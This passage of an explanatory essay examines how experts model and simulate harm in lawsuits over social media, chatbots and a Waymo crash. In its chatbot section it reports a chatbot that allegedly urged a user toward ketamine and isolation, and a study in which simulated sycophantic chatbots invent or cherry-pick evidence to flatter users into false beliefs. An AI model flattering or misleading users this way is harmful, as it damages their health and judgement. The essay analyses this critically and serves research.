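| Kelly O'Donnell, the state's economist | $3.7 billion | 15 years |
| The state's final request | $953 million | 15 years |
| Meta's economist | $27 million | |
| The court | $567 million | 5 years |

About $2.8 billion of O'Donnell's estimate was for treatment. Meta's economist called the proposal more "a spending plan" than an abatement plan (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*). After the trial, the state asked for $953 million as Meta's "equitable share" of the cost (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). That is 26 per cent of $3.7 billion.

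These differences mostly concern what counts as abatement. Meta compared the state's request to making a factory that had polluted a lake pay 15 years of medical bills for everyone with cancer. Biedscheid agreed in part. He held that a 15-year plan would treat harms that did not yet exist, and he cut the period to five years. He also refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics. He then made a further reduction, which he described as reflecting Meta's "market share", because other companies shared the responsibility.

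The judge didn't state the percentage, but we can estimate it. If the state's plan spread its $3.7 billion evenly over 15 years, the first five would cost $1.23 billion, and $567 million is 46 per cent of that. Treatment alone gives almost the same share, since the $420 million he allowed is 45 per cent of a third of $2.8 billion. On that assumption, he charged Meta with nearly half of the cost, although the state had asked it to pay only about a quarter. His share would match the state's only if the first five years accounted for about 60 per cent of the 15-year total. Some of the work, such as training teachers, would come early, but other parts would take years to build up.

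Neither percentage has an obvious basis in teenagers' behaviour. Meta accounts for 35 per cent of the combined daily-use figures for YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and less if Snapchat is included. Biedscheid noted that Meta had not proposed its own division of the harm. Meta may have avoided giving a figure because that would have meant conceding that there was harm to divide.

An attributable fraction could have been useful at this stage because, as in the tobacco cases, the state does not need to know which children social media made ill. If it treats 1,000 teenagers with depression and Ward is right, it can charge social media companies for 260 of them. But the judge never mentions Ward's percentages in the paragraphs that set the amount, though they may have influenced the plan the judge started from. The sum is better understood as the judge's decision about what was fair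 than as the output of a model.

The ruling has had a mixed reception. Lubin (2026), who testified for the state, welcomes it in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* as the first to find that a social media platform caused a public nuisance. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares it with the treatment of lead paint manufacturers and polluting factories.

### One woman's case in Los Angeles

A state can win by showing harm to a population, but an individual claimant has to connect the product to her own illness. A 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley G.M. was the first to do so before a jury, in a California state court case against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google.

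The companies first tried to exclude her experts. California judges don't apply the federal Rule 702, but they have a similar duty to screen expert testimony under *Sargon v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 decision of the state's highest court. In that case, a small maker of dental implants with a yearly profit of about $100,000 said it would have become a market leader if a clinical trial had not been botched. Its expert compared it with the largest companies in the industry and estimated its lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion. The trial judge excluded this as speculation, and the high court agreed. It also warned judges not to exclude an opinion merely because they find another one more persuasive.

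In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed the causation experts in the social media cases to testify, which meant only that a jury could hear them. Published studies can also support the claim that social media can cause depression more easily than they can support a forecast of one firm's profits, so the two rulings are compatible.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google were negligent and to blame for the woman's depression and anxiety. She had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she won $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent.

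That 70 per cent is Meta's share of the blame between two companies, not the probability that Meta caused her illness, and it does not come from a population study. If Ward's figures for New Mexico applied to her, and she were a typical young person with depression, the chance that social media caused it would be about a quarter. Her own history could raise that considerably, since she started unusually young and could not stop. California's substantial-factor test also required the jurors to believe only that the apps had contributed more than trivially to her harm, not that she would have been entirely well without them.

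Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts keep rejecting the science behind this verdict and New Mexico's. It also objects that the claimants' lawyers got around Section 230 by describing editorial decisions about other people's posts as product design defects. The first criticism is too strong if it means that there is no evidence of harm. It is fairer as a warning about the size of the harm, since the deactivation trials found only small average benefits from leaving a platform. A small average effect can still include serious harm to a few people, and the jury that heard this woman's evidence had to decide whether she was one of them.

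Defence lawyers at the firm Hollingsworth have also criticised the screening of experts in the federal cases, arguing that judges left basic questions of reliability to the jury. But the federal court excluded some of the defence experts' opinions too. Stricter screening would also apply to any expert for Meta who claims that a correlation is harmless without having measured the alternative.

### The states settle

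The largest case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children and hiding the harm. Their trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury. About a week later, on 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Other reports put the maximum at $16.8 billion or $17.1 billion.

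Meta also agreed to cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop notifications during school hours, and limit features such as like counts. Several of these resemble the measures Biedscheid had ordered three weeks earlier.

Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, reports that the trial could have cost Meta as much as $1.4 trillion, about seven times its 2025 revenue. The $17 billion settlement is little more than 1 per cent of that. The gap is almost useless as a measure of how much harm the states could have proved, because both sides were weighing the chance of an extreme verdict, the odds on appeal and, for Meta, the prospect of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to a jury.

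Tennessee had been trying its own case before a jury since late July. Its attorney general argued that Meta's researchers had found harm to teenagers' mental health and that the company never warned the public. Meta had just begun its defence when the states' deal was announced. Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement, a record for the state. Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*, describes the company's own papers as central to the lawsuit. Such papers suit a claim of concealment because a memo can show what the company knew without a simulation of what would have happened had it acted differently. The state would need a model to show how many teenagers an honest warning would have protected.

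The two verdicts against Meta are not yet final. The company appealed against the Los Angeles verdict in July 2026 (AP, 2026). It has said it will also appeal in New Mexico, where it owes a total of $942 million for the jury's penalty and the abatement fund. The five-year abatement period there pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. Even if the appeals court thinks that Ward mistook correlation for cause, it could still uphold the nuisance finding based on paragraph 96.

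## Models of feeds, chatbots and driverless cars

Ward's estimates for New Mexico treated social media as a single exposure and did not represent how a feed chooses what to show. An expert could instead simulate the product itself. Her success would depend on how well people understand the steps between the software and the injury. Those steps are clearest for a driverless car and least clear for a feed, whose effects may build up over years. A chatbot falls in between, because its maker can run the software again on the same message but can't calculate how the reply will affect the person reading it.

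### What a feed adds to its users' tastes

The crudest way to measure a recommendation system's effect is to count clicks on its recommendations. Such counts attribute roughly 10 to 30 per cent of websites' activity and revenue to these systems. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains that this is probably an overestimate, because a shopper who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves on Amazon might have searched for a hat anyway.

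Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's taste. They took 125 real viewing histories of 120 videos each, including 93 histories heavy in far-right content, and set up four automated accounts, or bots, for each history. All four bots watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence of their tastes. One bot then watched the videos that the real person had watched next. The other three each followed a fixed rule. One played the top suggestion in the sidebar beside the current video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

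The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel, then subtracted the score of each rule-following bot from that of the bot that copied the person. On a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. So people's actual viewing was more partisan than the videos reached by following recommendations alone, especially if they already watched a lot of far-right videos.

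In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, but the homepage still suggested a few far-right videos after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. They compared real viewers with bots that only follow recommendations, but a claim of harm requires comparing real viewers with the same viewers on a YouTube without recommendations. The real viewers had seen recommendations all along, so their viewing histories already include any influence the system had on them.

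The experiment cannot measure how partisan a person's viewing would have been without any recommendations. Suppose a man's videos average 0.20 on the partisan scale and the rule-following bot's average 0.12, so the system looks moderating. If he would have averaged 0.10 without recommendations, the system has doubled the partisanship of what he watches.

The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. Testing the earlier version would mean recreating it, which the researchers believe is impossible. New tests with bots could therefore do little to support a person's claim that the old algorithm harmed her, unless the company has kept a working copy.

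Bots have no opinions or moods to change, so an experiment on how a feed affects them needs people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. In the main design, participants chose from four suggestions after each video. A "slanted" system offered three videos from the same political side as the last one and one from the other side, while a "balanced" system offered two from each. The slanted system had little effect on political attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use. It is also no evidence about effects on depression.

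Other platforms may behave differently. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that bots' feeds leaned Republican. To check whether popularity could explain this, the researchers modelled the feeds that would result if TikTok recommended videos purely by measures such as views, likes and shares. This is a sensible check, but a video's likes depend partly on how often TikTok has already shown it, so the modelled feed still reflects the algorithm's influence. Findings about TikTok may also date quickly, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier results were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

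The platform could answer many of these questions by changing the inputs to its own software. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that outsiders can't do this and have to observe real accounts instead. If a 14-year-old's account receives different videos from a 25-year-old's, the cause could be the declared age or the way each person uses the app. The paper proposes using AI agents that behave identically while their accounts give the platform different information. In a lawsuit about children's feeds, this method could show whether the platform treats a declared 14-year-old differently, but not how the videos affect children.

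A simulation of the whole network, with users who respond to one another, can include more of the causal chain, but it must also account for events outside the platform. The social network model that Verdolotti and colleagues calibrated to Italian posts about vaccines cannot represent news, and it fit the data worst around events such as Italy's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. Verdolotti and colleagues could tolerate those gaps because they were studying bans. If a model of teenagers' moods in 2020 and 2021 left out the pandemic, researchers might attribute the effects of closed schools to the feed.

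### A simulated user and an agreeable chatbot

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 such cases, along with reports that link the serious ones to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful death lawsuits.

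Many people blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly. Chandra and colleagues simulated how this could lead someone into a false belief. Their simulated user starts out undecided about a claim, for example that vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

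1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and invents it if necessary.
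4. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Every reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, which is 0.6/0.4. She needs 12 more misleading replies than correct ones to go from even odds to 99 per cent certainty that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. With an impartial chatbot, the probability of ever reaching that point is (0.4/0.6)¹², or less than 1 per cent. With a sycophantic one, her own opinion influences the evidence she receives. After five replies in the same direction, she is 88 per cent sure, so she will probably repeat the opinion and hear it confirmed again.

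Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. The share that ended in a catastrophic spiral rose from almost none with an impartial chatbot to half with one that always flattered the user. Even a chatbot that flattered the user in 10 per cent of its replies produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one. As a control, the researchers simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user had said. It also misled some users, but fewer, and this comparison separates the effect of agreement from that of false information.

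They then tested two remedies. The first, stopping the chatbot from inventing anything, reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to present. At least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the false belief 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 per cent for a piece chosen at random. A user who is already convinced that vaccines are dangerous will therefore hear more evidence for that belief than against it, although every statement is true.

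The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This also helped, but moderate sycophancy still misled some users. Very sycophantic chatbots did less damage to warned users than moderately sycophantic ones, because their flattery was easier to notice.

The simulation shows that a chatbot's agreement can lead even a perfectly logical person into a false belief, so gullibility is not a necessary part of the explanation. It does not show that this happened to Torres or anyone else. Chandra and colleagues set the starting belief, the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversation by hand, rather than fitting them to real users. They cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of replies, but that estimate describes the chatbots, not their users.

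They also argue that ideal reasoners set an upper limit on how well real people can resist. That doesn't follow, because real people differ from the simulated user in more than how well they reason. She hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas most people have friends, doctors and other sources of information.

She also starts out undecided. Someone who initially gives a delusion a one in 1,000 chance of being true would need a net 29 misleading replies, instead of 12, to become 99 per cent certain of it, and would hardly ever voice it at first. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical starting point reduces the number of spirals, though the differences between the chatbots remain. The model is therefore better suited to comparing chatbot designs than to estimating how many people a chatbot has harmed.

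Testers can also have a second language model play a patient with a delusion and see how a real chatbot replies. A reply that encourages the "patient" to stop taking medication is direct evidence of a fault in the product. If the patient then declines, that is only the second model's prediction of what such a patient would say, so it is not evidence of injury. The prediction may also be inaccurate. Composta and colleagues used uncensored language models for their simulated Italian voters because safety filters could make ordinary models refuse controversial topics. A model trained to give sensible answers may likewise drop a delusion more easily than a real patient would.

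### Counting people in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. To turn this into an estimate of harm, an expert has to subtract those who would have been in crisis anyway:

crises due to the chatbot = weekly users × (share in crisis − share who would have been in crisis anyway)

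Suppose she allows for errors in OpenAI's detection by drawing the first share at random from between 0.06 and 0.08 per cent, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. She then has to choose a value for the second share, which nobody has measured:

| Share in crisis anyway | Middle result | 95 per cent of results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 400,000 caused | 324,000 to 476,000 caused |
| 0.06% | 80,000 caused | 4,000 to 156,000 caused |
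| 0.07% | None | 76,000 prevented to 76,000 caused |
| 0.08% | 80,000 prevented | 4,000 to 156,000 prevented |

OpenAI's figure is the same in every row, so whether the chatbot appears to cause hundreds of thousands of crises or prevent tens of thousands depends entirely on the second share. The chatbot might prevent some crises by persuading people to see a doctor.

General statistics on psychosis would be only a rough guide to that share. ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and habits, and people who are already becoming ill may use it more, like the vulnerable people in Model B. The expert would also need medical records or interviews for the comparison, because OpenAI looked for signs in conversations, which would not exist without the chatbot.

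Detection errors matter too, because the signs are so rare. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 10,000, those errors would account for about 80,000 of the 560,000 people. The expert also can't multiply the weekly figure by 52 to get an annual one, because the same person may show signs for months.

OpenAI could learn more by giving a randomly chosen group of users a less agreeable version of its chatbot and comparing their later rate of illness with that of other users. This would measure the effect of the chatbot's agreeableness, but not of having a chatbot at all.

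In one person's lawsuit, the transcript is probably more useful than any count, because it shows what the claimant believed before the chatbot replied and what she wrote next. An expert could also take the conversation up to a certain message and have a less agreeable version of the chatbot answer it. The first new reply would be real output from the product, but the claimant never saw it. The expert would have to invent her response, and after a few exchanges would be simulating most of the conversation.

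### Re-running a crash

A crash lasts only seconds, so simulating one requires far fewer assumptions. An engineer can re-run the crash from the car's log, using the recorded road and traffic. To test whether a person would have done better, she replaces the driverless software with a model of a human driver.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The taxi, which had no one inside, was coming the other way at 17 mph. The girl had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

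Five days later, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the taxi had braked hard and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That difference would matter, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

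Simple physics shows where such a figure comes from:

impact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × braking rate × (distance − approach speed × delay)

The distance is how far ahead the child appears, and the delay is the time between her appearance and the start of braking. Waymo's post gives neither. For illustration, suppose that she appeared eight metres ahead and that the car could brake at eight metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. These delays then reproduce Waymo's two speeds, and small changes produce very different ones:

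| Approach speed | Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.64 seconds | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.7 seconds | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.9 seconds | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.1 seconds | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.9 seconds | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.9 seconds | No collision |

A difference of about a quarter of a second in reaction time accounts for the whole gap between hitting the child at 6 mph and at 14 mph. A slightly quicker human would have done nearly as well as the software, and a slightly slower one would not have braked at all before the impact. Waymo gave an approximate speed for the human driver but no range. A human with the same reaction time who approached at 12 mph would have stopped in time, if the child had still appeared eight metres ahead.

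This is still a much stronger use of simulation than any model of a feed or chatbot. Engineers can measure how quickly the car brakes on a test track, and the event is too short for an error of a tenth of a second to compound as it could in a simulation of someone's life. Outsiders can also check parts of the account. The NTSB has video from the taxi and from a school security camera, and its preliminary account confirms the 17 mph figure but doesn't give a speed at impact.

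### The assumed driver and the start of the clock

The simulated human driver is the weakest part of the simulation. Waymo's post doesn't name its model, but the company has published one called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) says that NIEON's reaction times and manoeuvres come from research on human drivers, but that no real driver performs at its level because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best, while a human has to choose one.

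Software that outperforms this model driver has therefore outperformed a good driver, at least at reacting. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated the model driver and Waymo's software in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. The model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and Waymo's software reduced it by 93 per cent, and the risk was lower with the software in every conflict. But Waymo's own researchers developed the benchmark, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to some situations takes expert judgement. An opposing expert should therefore have access to the code and the settings used for the crash in question.

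Other assumptions about the driver can determine a simulation's result. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulates a car following another that brakes suddenly. A widely used driver model on its default settings produced no collisions, because it keeps a very large gap to the car ahead. To study crashes, the researchers had to include a realistic range of timid and aggressive drivers. A company could just as easily make its software look good by comparing it with an unusually bad driver.

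The engineer also has to decide when the driver's reaction time begins. In a laboratory, a timer starts when a light comes on. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no such moment, and describes an approach that starts timing when a driver first sees surprising evidence of a conflict. In Santa Monica, that could be when any part of the girl became visible beyond the SUV, or when enough of her was visible to show that she was running. The choice affects the result because a car at 17 mph travels three-quarters of a metre in a tenth of a second.

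A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks Waymo's claim follows the approach of NIEON, which leaves out any caution the driver should already have shown. He argues that a child stepping out between cars is to be expected at school drop-off time. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called on Waymo to release its video.

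Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding well once it has begun, and their study covers only the response. Waymo did not mention this limitation in its post about Santa Monica. In Waymo's defence, the taxi was already travelling well below the 25 mph speed limit, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier, and the school run was still going on around it.

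The choice of driver is another choice of baseline. In a simulation without the taxi, the girl crosses safely, so in that sense the taxi caused her injury. If she had to show that careless driving caused it, the right comparison would be with a reasonably careful driver, who might have approached more slowly than Waymo's attentive one. Waymo's figure comes from a third comparison, which tests whether its software reacts faster than an attentive human who is already in the same position at the same speed.

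The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is interested in what a careful driver would have done. On 28 January, the day Waymo published its claim, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the taxi showed appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately and had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March.

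To answer NHTSA's question, a simulation would have to start before the girl appeared, perhaps at the stop sign outside the school where the taxi had just dropped off a passenger. It would also need a rule for how much a careful driver slows down beside a queue of parents' cars. Engineers could base this rule on recordings of people driving past schools, but many of those people may drive too fast, so someone would have to decide how careful the simulated driver should be.
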